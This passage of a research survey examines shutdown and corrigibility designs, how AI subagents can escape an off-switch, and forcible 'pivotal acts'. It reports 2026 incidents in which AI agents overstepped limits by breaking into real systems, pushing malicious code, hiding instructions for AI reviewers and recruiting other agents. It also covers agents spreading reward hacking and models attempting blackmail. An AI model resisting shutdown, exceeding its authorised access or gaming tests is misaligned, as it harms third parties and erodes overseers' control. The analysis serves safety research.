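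| Task | Plan | Chance of success | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill a cauldron | Carry a bucket | 0.9 | 1 |
| Fill a cauldron | Take over the world first | 0.999 | 100 |
| Stop every dangerous AI project | Do only that | 0.9 | 100 |
| Stop every dangerous AI project | Take over the world first | 0.999 | 105 |

For the cauldron, any weight λ between 0.001 and 0.9 makes the bucket the best plan. For the pivotal act, the restrained plan beats doing nothing only if λ is below 0.009, and it beats taking over only if λ is above about 0.02. No weight satisfies both conditions. Designers who gradually lowered λ would see the AI do nothing until λ fell just below 0.0095, and then see it take over the world.

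The numbers are invented, but Armstrong and Levinstein warned of such a jump. Under Turner's safety condition, the penalty for catastrophic plans would be, for example, ten times the penalty for the most drastic plan that people would want. A factor of ten seems unlikely here, because an AI that can find and disable every GPU on Earth already has much of the power it would need to take over.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggested ways to get a large result from low-impact AIs. In the asteroid example, one AI calculates the laser's horizontal coordinate and another calculates the vertical one. Each AI's objective counts only the case where the other is switched off. The laser misses in that case, so a correct coordinate has little impact. But both AIs are actually on, and the laser hits. This works only if neither AI acts on evidence that the other is running. That may be possible when each AI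 only outputs a number, but it is hardly possible for machines that spend months tracking down GPUs.

Another option is to leave the AI's written output out of the penalty. The AI could then design a pivotal act for people to carry out, while the penalty discouraged it from influencing the world in any other way. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledged that the message could still be very dangerous. For example, it might contain instructions for building an AI without limits, and the people reading it would have to recognize what the instructions were for.

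They also considered exempting one good result from the penalty. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a stock is chosen at random if the AI is off. The penalty would then compare a world where the AI's advice succeeds with one where the random choice happens to succeed, a one-in-a-thousand chance. To keep this safe, they wanted lucky success without the AI to be reasonably likely. A random message would almost never lead people to end the danger from AI, so the method offers little protection where the planners of a pivotal act need it most.

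## Shutdown that must reach every subagent

The abort command that Arbital requires for the car-painting AI must stop any machines the AI has built, as well as the AI's own computer. One proposal would restrict the AI to "abortable" plans, which it could turn into low-impact plans fairly quickly at any moment. That requires a sound measure of impact, but an AI can defeat the leading measures by building a second agent.

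Other researchers have looked for a design that gives the AI no reason to resist the command or to build machines that ignore it. Most study a simplified case in which people control one AI with a shutdown button.

### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the name "corrigible" to an AI that cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such an AI doesn't deceive its programmers. If its shutdown button breaks, it repairs the button or at least reports the fault. It creates new agents only if they are corrigible too. For the button alone, the researchers listed five requirements:

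1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues wanted an AI that never has an incentive to block its shutdown button, deceive people or build agents without buttons. They thought the obvious approach, penalising these actions, would only make a clever AI search for methods that the definitions of those actions had missed. They compared it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to fight the heating coil.

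The model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. One utility function, U_N, describes the agent's normal goal, and another, U_S, rewards it for shutting down properly. Simply switching from U_N to U_S when the button is pressed can give the agent a reason to jam the button. Suppose finishing the job is worth 100 points, shutting down is worth 50, and the programmers have a 10 per cent chance of pressing the button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95 points. If it gives up 2 points' worth of work to jam the button, it expects 98, so it jams the button.

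If shutting down is worth 150 points instead, the agent has a reason to get itself shut down, perhaps by frightening the programmers. Only a value of 100 removes both this incentive and the incentive to avoid shutdown, and the right value changes whenever the agent's prospects do. For example, an agent that wins the lottery has more to lose by shutting down, so the value would have to rise.

### Utility indifference

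Stuart Armstrong's solution was to have the agent keep recalculating the right value. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent's score is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(*a*) if someone does

where *a* is the agent's first action and

f(*a*) = E[U_N | nobody presses; *a*] − E[U_S | someone presses; *a*]

The first part of f adds the score the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second part subtracts the score it expects for shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, and gains nothing by changing the chance that someone will. When someone presses it, f is already fixed, so the agent can raise its score only by shutting down as well as it can.

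The same compensating term also removes any reason to make sure that subagents stop. Suppose the car-painting AI writes the software for its robots, then shuts itself down if someone presses the button. Robots that obey the button take slightly longer to program, so the AI would score 99 for its painting if it makes them obey and 100 if it doesn't. U_S is 0 for a complete shutdown and −1,000 if any robots keep going.

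| | Robots that obey the button | Robots that ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| U_S if someone presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Payment f | 99 − 0 = 99 | 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 |
| Total if someone presses | 99 | 100 |

The AI chooses the robots that ignore the button because doing so gains it one point. The penalty of 1,000 has no effect because f offsets it, as it would a penalty of a million. When someone presses the button, the AI switches itself off and the robots carry on painting. Soares and colleagues proved more generally that an indifferent agent won't sacrifice any progress on its normal goal, however small, to keep its subagents under control. If both kinds of robot were equally easy to program, the AI would have no reason to prefer either.

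The formula also makes the agent act as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 points. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might instead plan to do something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press it.

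Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. They expected the subagent problem to be harder, because the refund is central to how indifference works. They also saw a conflict between two of their requirements. An agent can't do exactly what best serves its normal goal and also put effort into keeping its subagents under control. Designers also can't tell it to keep them under control above all else, because it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

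Shutting down is also hard to define for an AI that has started a large job. If it is halfway through constructing a building, halting all the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but taking the building apart would require part of the AI to keep running for hours or days.

### Holtman's car factory

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020), a revision of a 2019 paper, presents a safety layer designed to meet all five requirements. Its running example is an AI in charge of a car factory. The AI gets 2 points for each petrol car it makes and 1 for each electric car. People eventually press a button to end petrol production, after which the AI loses 2 points for each new petrol car. The AI can give up a tenth of its production to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later.

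In simulations, an AI without the safety layer lobbied to delay the button press whenever it had any power to do so. In one set of runs, raising the reward for electric cars made after the press to exactly 2 points stopped the lobbying. With a higher reward, the AI lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman's safety layer builds on Armstrong's idea that the agent should calculate the balancing reward itself, and adds an incentive for the agent to protect the layer.

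In the model, an action is any set of commands that the AI could send to any machine or subagent that might exist. Subagents, successors, people and the weather are all part of the physics that determines what happens next, so the model doesn't need a definition of a subagent. Holtman proved that the layer works as intended in a large set of "non-hostile" universes, and counts the subagent requirement among those the layer meets.

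That condition matters for a pivotal act because an AI sent to stop every rival project would give many capable people a reason to attack it. A hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the safety layer, and Holtman left open how to make an agent fail gracefully after a successful attack. The simulated AI also predicted its small world perfectly, which no real system can do. Holtman later described an agent that satisfies all five requirements and is still less corrigible than people would want.

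### Counting subagents as part of the shutdown

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define shutdown, S = 0, to mean that the AI and all its subagents have shut down. They model this separately from the AI's decision to obey, so their model can represent an AI that tries to obey but can't because it has already built subagents that won't stop.

Carey and Everitt call an AI "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions. It must be obedient, so that a request for shutdown always leads to S = 0. It must ensure that the person in charge is vigilant, meaning they ask for shutdown whenever letting the AI continue would be worse than stopping it. And it must be cautious, so that shutting it down leaves people, on average, no worse off than some neutral level. They proved that such an AI does people no net harm on average.

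The caution condition exists because an AI could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. A pivotal act might make an AI indispensable even if nobody intended it. If one AI is all that keeps dangerous rivals in check, switching it off could be disastrous, even if it would obey.

Carey and Everitt also compared utility indifference with a variant called causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor had proposed. It chooses the plan with the highest value of

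E[U_N | do(nobody presses)] + E[U_S | do(someone presses)]

Here "do" means the calculation sets the button's state from outside, so the agent ignores any influence its actions have on whether someone presses the button. The agent still has to prepare for both cases. In the robot example, robots that obey the button score 99 + 0 = 99, and those that ignore it score 100 − 1,000 = −900. The agent therefore takes the extra time to program robots that will stop.

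According to the proof, a causally indifferent agent is shutdown instructable if two assumptions hold. The first is that some plan keeps the AI able to obey. The second is that a large enough penalty for failing to shut down produces an agent that is cautious and ensures vigilance. Utility indifference requires the much stronger assumption that the agent will still be able to obey no matter what it has built in pursuit of its normal goal, which assumes that the problem of the robots does not arise.

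This is an advance because it gives the AI a reason to keep its subagents under control, but that reason depends on how S is defined. If the definition leaves out programs on rented computers, the AI loses nothing by leaving them running, and designers again face Armstrong's problem of defining a subagent without loopholes. Carey and Everitt noted that researchers had paid little attention to what shutdown means for a system that runs an electricity grid or has outsourced its work to other agents. Causal indifference also gives the AI no incentive to keep people properly informed, so they might not know when to press the button.

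### Why useful agents tend to care about the button

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the shutdown button but not subagents. He proved three theorems about agents that need not maximise expected utility. He noted that his definition of the problem is narrower than corrigibility, which also covers the new subagents an agent creates.

One theorem concerns agents that meet six conditions, including having consistent preferences and thinking at least one step ahead. Such an agent will try to prevent people from pressing the shutdown button if it prefers what happens when nobody presses it, and will try to get someone to press it if it prefers what happens when someone does.

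Another theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have such a preference. Suppose an AI can discover zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts for a given length of life. There are then 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the AI's preferences are "complete", any small improvement to one of two tied options breaks the tie. Thornley showed that such an AI can be neutral about at most six of the 36 pairs. His remaining theorem states that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button later.

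Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objected that the theorem about preventing a press of the shutdown button ignores what an agent learns from a request to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the disgusting thing in its mouth but drops it when told to. Likewise, an AI that cares about human preferences might take an urgent request as evidence that continuing would be catastrophic. This is a fair criticism of any claim that all capable agents will resist shutdown. But designers most need the button when they have failed to make the AI care about people's wishes, and Thorstad's reply offers little reassurance in that case. Thorstad also leaves out the requirement that an agent preserve people's control as it builds other agents.

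### Agents that do not trade one lifespan against another

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposed avoiding the theorems' conclusions by designing agents with incomplete preferences. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent. A POST agent can prefer one two-day life to another, but it has no preference between a two-day life and a three-day one, however good or bad either is.

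His example is an AI that wants only paperclips and can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting shutdown:

| | If shut down early | If shut down late | Average number of paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists, because resisting yields more paperclips on average. But for either length of life, allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting. Thornley proved that, under some further conditions he expects competent agents to meet, a POST agent is "neutral", meaning that it never accepts a worse result just to make one length of life more likely than another. So here it allows shutdown. The proof covers every situation in which resisting leaves the agent worse off for at least one length of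 life and better off for none. Thornley thinks this includes almost all situations, since resistance takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could use for its goal.

Some evidence suggests that developers can train such agents. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who gave agents in small grid worlds less reward for repeatedly choosing the same game length. The agents came close to the highest possible scores for neutrality and for collecting coins in the time they had. But Thorstad points out that neutrality can make agents forgo large rewards. If an agent can extend a game from two steps to five, it will still choose the short game half the time, however many extra coins the long one offers. An AI working on a pivotal act for months might similarly devote no resources to protecting its own power supply, if its designers count a power failure as a shutdown.

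A forum post, *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, raises the worry that incomplete preferences will not stay incomplete. An agent with gaps in its preferences can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off, like the tea drinker who pays for each swap, so it may have a reason to fill the gaps. Thornley replied that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to the plan irrational, but he argued that designers need only train an agent to do it.

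### Thornley on the subagent gap

Neutrality does not ensure that subagents stop. Thornley gives the example of a paperclip AI that builds a factory on top of its only shutdown button because the site is convenient. He calls this accidental resistance and suggests providing several ways to shut the AI down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

The car-painting robots could cause the same kind of accident. Suppose that skipping the extra programming lets the AI paint 41 cars instead of 40 if it shuts down after one day, and 100 instead of 99 if it shuts down after two. Using robots that ignore the button then gets more cars painted in both cases, so a neutral AI that cares only about painted cars must choose them. It would not give up any painted cars to make its robots either ignore the button or obey it.

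Thornley acknowledged this gap in an online reply to a reader, saying it is hard to ensure that agents always prefer to create subagents that people can shut down. He finds this tolerable for several reasons. The easiest new agent for an AI to make is an exact copy of itself, and a copy of a neutral agent is also neutral. To make a capable agent that isn't neutral, the AI would probably have to train one, and it would then face its own alignment problem. People can also watch for this one activity more easily than for every possible form of resistance. And since a neutral AI won't give anything up to postpone shutdown, it won't give anything up to hide its subagents, so people should be able to notice them and intervene.

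These reasons are strongest for an AI that builds new minds from scratch. An AI can now delegate work to a model that another company has already trained, or write a simple program that repeats a job until someone finds the program. Neither requires it to solve an alignment problem. Even a neutral copy could run on a computer that the original's shutdown button doesn't reach. The copy would not resist shutdown, but people would have to know where it was. Although a neutral AI won't give anything up to keep a subagent secret, the subagent may still be hard to notice because it works quickly or far away.

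### Subagents that inherit the goals

Nayebi's design with five ranked goals includes a condition called "corrigible progeny", which requires every subagent to shut down on request, leave the off-switch alone and create only subagents that do the same. Nayebi presents the design as the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, a simple model in which a person can let an AI act or turn it off.

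The progeny condition holds by definition in Nayebi's model. A "spawn" action starts a new agent from code, model weights or a prompt, and the new agent always receives its parent's goals. Inheritance is therefore an assumption, and the proof does not show that the AI would choose to pass on its goals. The main theorem limits the probability that the AI acts without approval, turns itself off, lies or takes an irreversible step, but it does not cover the possibility that a subagent fails to inherit the goals.

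An engineer could build such a rule into the software that launches new agents. The rule would work as long as the AI had no other way to start one. But an AI that can write files might leave a program for someone else to run, and one that can send messages might instruct another company's model.

The theorem also applies only to agents that care very little about the future. Let γ be the value the agent gives to one round of activity relative to the round before, and let α₄ be the weight on the fourth goal, keeping its impact low. The theorem requires a safety margin smaller than α₄ to exceed 2*B*γ/(1 − γ), where *B* is more than four times α₄. This is possible only if

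8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, so γ < 1/9

An agent covered by the guarantee must therefore value each round less than a ninth as much as the one before. The theorem's upper bound on the probability of failure also grows more than ninefold with every extra round. With ten rounds, the bound is hundreds of millions of times as high as with one, so it is informative only if the AI's learning and planning are almost free of error. A pivotal act that takes months of planning is far beyond what the guarantee can usefully cover.

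Nayebi also considered what happens if an attacker overwrites an agent's goals. No general procedure can decide whether any given altered agent will ever break the rules, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program ever stops. Checking an agent's behaviour over a fixed number of steps is feasible, so people could check a subagent for a limited period and then stop it or check it again, but only if they know it exists and can still reach it.

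## What present AI agents show about keeping to a task

Shutdown designs tend to assume that an AI will respect its limits and pass them on to any agent it creates. Companies now run language models for hours at a time, alone or in teams, so researchers can check how often those assumptions hold. Most of the evidence dates from 2026, and some comes from accidents.

### Security exercises that spilled into real systems

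In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to find a secret (the flag) on a fictional company's computers. The testers told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

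Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on the intended computers, came across a real company with nearly the same name as the target, and downloaded and altered its users' records. An unreleased research model broke into neighbouring systems belonging to other organisations after the test environment automatically shut down its target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command didn't work, and it then entered someone else's machine. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems, probably all run by security companies that check new packages, installed it. One of these systems leaked login details, which the model used to open a company's live database.

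None of these models turned to a goal of its own. Anthropic found that they all kept working on the exercise and never hid evidence or coordinated with other agents. They did, however, treat almost anything that might produce the flag as part of the job. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to cover an expense, as instrumental convergence would predict.

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way. In one experiment, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of a real system in only about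 1 per cent of its actions.

The researchers also replayed the Mythos 5 run from points before the harm, with altered evidence. At one of these points, the model stated that the internet was real in about 11 per cent of replays, and stronger evidence raised this to 88 per cent. But it went beyond the exercise in about 45 per cent of replays, whatever the evidence. Telling the model outright that it had reached the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it then searched for a simulated way to upload it.

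Reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in bounds made it more likely to stop, but the effect faded quickly. It stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 55 per cent when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and in 40 per cent after three turns. Without a reminder it never stopped. Three turns is a short time in a task like this, as the original run lasted almost 1,900 actions. The experiment tested reminders only once the model was already heading towards harm, so a limit set at the outset might work better.

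*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports a related weakness in eight models. As conversations grew longer, the models kept following instructions to do something almost perfectly, but they followed some prohibitions less reliably. Most of the decay was in a rule against bullet points, which is very different from a rule against entering other people's computers.

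Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was allowed to attack. It raised the question of permission in only 1.5 per cent of replays, although supporters of task-directed AI hope that such a system will ask about unclear orders. When Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack and whether the authorisation covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it did not. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the real site from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct note from its operator cut that share to zero.

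When the researchers told the research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of losing its target. Part of the danger therefore came from an order that the model could neither carry out nor drop. Designers can easily give a model permission to quit in an exercise, but this is harder for a pivotal act, where they need an AI that keeps going through setbacks that look final.

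The incidents are weaker evidence of disobedience than they may appear. None of the prompts listed which systems were in bounds, so the models violated a limit that a sensible person would have inferred but that nobody had stated. They had been instructed to carry out attacks, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. Anthropic was also evaluating its own models, often with other language models as graders, and has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further case as serious.

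Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80 per cent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing in about 30 per cent, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because that was true, it is hard to know what they would do on a real network.

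### The British test and its replays

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, except that its testers had deliberately enabled internet access. They ran one security challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

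In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the challenge in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently. Knowing that it is doing harm therefore doesn't reliably stop an agent, and a monitor that trusts the agent's stated reasons may miss the harm. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

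In the July incident, two agents that had been given no subagents tried to recruit other AIs, which comes closer to the subagent problem than anything in Anthropic's four cases. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one agent hid instructions in its code for any AI assistant that might review it. In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent published its account details so that other agents taking the same test could use them, and later left written advice on how to coordinate.

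The agents were apparently seeking help with the exercise rather than trying to get around a limit on themselves. Still, an order to stop the recruiting agent would not have stopped an agent it had recruited. UK AISI ran all the test agents and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it, but it would have had no such control over a stranger's coding assistant that followed the hidden instructions.

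Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behave better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may be better at detecting tests. If they are detecting tests, their lower rates of attack would be a poor guide to how they would behave in a real operation.

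### Restrictions that a lead agent fails to pass on

In July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed this and traced it to an agent with full access to the user's files, which the request had not authorised. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case as an example of a limit not reaching the agent that carries out an order.

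They measured how often this happens with 600 office tasks. Each task combined work the user wanted done with actions that needed the user's approval. For instance, the agents might have to check and prepare a batch of payments to suppliers without issuing any. The software offered them the tools for both. Five models did the tasks alone, in networks of equals and in hierarchies, where a lead agent divides the work and passes it down to workers:

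| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85% | 0.4% |
| Network of equals | 86% | 0.7% |
| Hierarchy, average of all versions | 97% | 11.7% |
| Hierarchy with one level of supervisors | 94% | 2.7% |
| Hierarchy with three levels of supervisors | 99% | 19.8% |

Networks of eight agents of equal rank broke limits about as rarely as networks of two, so the number of agents doesn't explain the difference. Networks with more levels also had more handoffs and more exposure to tools, so the study can't isolate the effect of depth. Over 70 per cent of the losses occurred at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the user's request.

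The most capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was the worst at passing restrictions on. It weakened or dropped the user's restriction in 44.7 per cent of its team runs, compared with 1.2 per cent for the small GPT-5.4 Nano. This did little harm when the workers were also copies of Sol, because they mostly avoided the forbidden actions anyway, and such actions occurred in only 1.0 per cent of tasks. When Sol led a team of Nano workers, forbidden actions occurred in 24.9 per cent of tasks, compared with 9.4 per cent for teams made up only of Nano. Companies have a strong reason to choose this mixture because cheap workers save money, and tests of Sol by itself would not reveal the risk.

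Xu and colleagues also compared two defences. The first stores the user's original request in a separate component, where the working agents cannot rewrite it, and checks every action against that request. This reduced forbidden actions in every combination of models and lowered the completion rate by only 1.6 percentage points overall. The second attaches the user's permissions to the work and lets each agent narrow but never widen them. It eliminated forbidden actions, but agents narrowed the permissions so much that completion fell by up to 36.3 points.

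So inheritance, which Nayebi's model assumes, was the less practical safeguard here. Checking against the original request is also limited, because it covers only actions that pass through the checkpoint.

The tasks took place in an artificial office and involved no coding or open internet. A language model judged whether a restriction had survived each handoff, and it agreed with human raters about 91 per cent of the time. The study included no attackers or hostile agents, so it shows that workers can lack a limit because the lead agent described the job badly. In Armstrong's corridor, by contrast, the first robot deliberately programs the second to get round a penalty.

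*SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI agents, describes a problem closer to Armstrong's case, which it calls "constraint laundering". An agent that may not do something calls on another agent that has no such restriction, and the second agent does it. SARC would apply the restriction to the second agent as well if that agent can check it, and would otherwise leave the check to the first agent. The proposal does not establish how often this happens in practice.

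A restriction can also lose its force while still appearing in the message. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied chains of three agents in 1,296 trials. In one example, a reviewer correctly finds that a document can't go out without security approval. The next agent calls the approval a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline, and the last agent asks to send the document. When the middle agent left the unresolved approval for someone further along to handle, the restriction lost its force in 76.7 per cent of trials and the last agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8 per cent. No forbidden actions followed when the middle agent passed the restriction on intact.

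The damage was easy to repair. Sun and colleagues restored the full restriction in 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, including who could lift it and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2 per cent to zero. Telling the last agent to check its authorisation reduced the rate to 1.6 per cent, but left the faulty message in place for anyone who used it later. These rates probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers chose styles of handoff likely to weaken a restriction and had the last agent proceed despite mere caveats.

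Strong models can preserve a message when that is their job. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) found no progressive loss along a chain of strong models told to relay information faithfully. A weak model did lose information, and when the researchers planted an error in its message, the error survived in at least 83 per cent of chains. In MasDrift, where the lead's job was to divide up work, even a strong model left things out. Similarly, *PerspectiveGap* (2026) reports that models writing instructions for subagents don't reliably work out what each one needs to know, so engineers still have to inspect and repair the instructions.

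A team planning a pivotal act could apply these findings by keeping the original instruction outside the chain of agents, checking each action against it, and not pairing a strong lead agent with careless workers. These measures address forgetfulness, but an agent trying to escape its limits would also look for actions that nobody checks.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

Workers can also stop following a restriction that all of them have received. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit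 a correct program that failed it.

When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of this increase to one sentence that told agents the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

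Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record also cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass a test that no honest program could pass. An early warning from an honest teammate worked better. When the record did not show whether the system had accepted a cheat, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. With one warning the number fell to 12, and with two to 2. But after the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

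Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But when the networks moved to another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a cheat that spreads on one problem may not spread on the next. Cheating also carried over less when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty record. After a handover, the figure was 39 per cent.

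Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials that showed it a cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. About 80 per cent of the agents in the 17 experiments were copies of a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and most experiments began with a cheat that the researcher had planted.

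These experiments bear on how far people can rely on copies of an AI to behave alike. Thornley took comfort from the idea that the easiest subagent for an AI to make is an exact copy, which would share its neutrality about shutdown. Vaid's agents were exact copies with the same instructions, yet they behaved very differently depending on what their teammates had done. Some copied a teammate's cheating, but no agent created another or had a goal that outlasted its task, so the results don't show an AI building a successor to escape a limit. Neutrality might prove more reliable than a rule against cheating, but developers would have to test it in teams. This matters for any job that needs as many agents as the Navier–Stokes proof did.

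### Whether trained restraint carries over

Developers can't rehearse a pivotal act, so an AI's restraint would have to carry over from situations it met in training to one that nobody has faced. Soares expected abilities to carry over much further than restraint. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested a similar carry-over of restraint in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which older Claude models could reach their goals through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

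The first approach, training on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well, lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the training examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1 per cent. But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so a low score on the dilemmas did not mean that the model was safer elsewhere.

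The researchers had more success with examples that looked nothing like the test. In these, a user facing an ethical problem asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful answer but takes no action itself. Training on these examples worked as well on the dilemmas as training on the large set of near-copies, while using one twenty-eighth of the text. It also produced the best overall score on an audit of misaligned behaviour. The quality of the answers was essential. The rate of misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

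Training on documents about that statement, together with fiction about AIs that behave admirably, also cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that teaching a model why some actions are better than others can work better than only showing it good behaviour.

This is evidence against the view that restraint never carries over, since advising a person is very different from acting alone with access to tools. But these methods have not been enough in practice. Anthropic has used them in training its models since Claude Opus 4.5, which came before Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and its pre-release checks did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 would behave. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour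 only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over, while Lindsey was describing what often happens.

None of these experiments tested whether a model would build safe subagents. A model that had learned good reasons for restraint might apply them when it designs or instructs another agent, but if it had learned a list of forbidden acts instead, the list might not include building an unsafe subagent.

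The small amount of harm so far also doesn't show that restraint is working. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An AI able to stop every dangerous project in the world would be far more capable, so METR's main reason for thinking the risk low would not apply to it.

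## The case against planning to act alone

Even if an AI kept perfectly to its task, its developers would still face the question of whether they should use it to stop everyone else. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch argued that an AGI developer's plan to shut down all the others by force does harm long before the developer can carry it out.

He counted any method as force if it violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. The developer might hack into competitors' computers and destroy their data. It might send out tiny robots to break their hardware without hurting anyone, or generate media campaigns to get them shut down by legal means. It might also demonstrate one of these powers and then bargain.

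### Harm from the intention alone

Such a developer has to hire people who will accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Critch expected these people to have trouble dealing in good faith with other institutions, and expected those institutions to stop wanting to work with them. One forum writer similarly would have hesitated to share some kinds of alignment ideas with MIRI, even privately, in case MIRI used them to attempt a pivotal act.

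Trust would also suffer inside the organisation. As an organisation grows, people no longer know all their colleagues, and some leave for other institutions. Existing staff may suspect that a new employee with conventional opinions will betray the plan.

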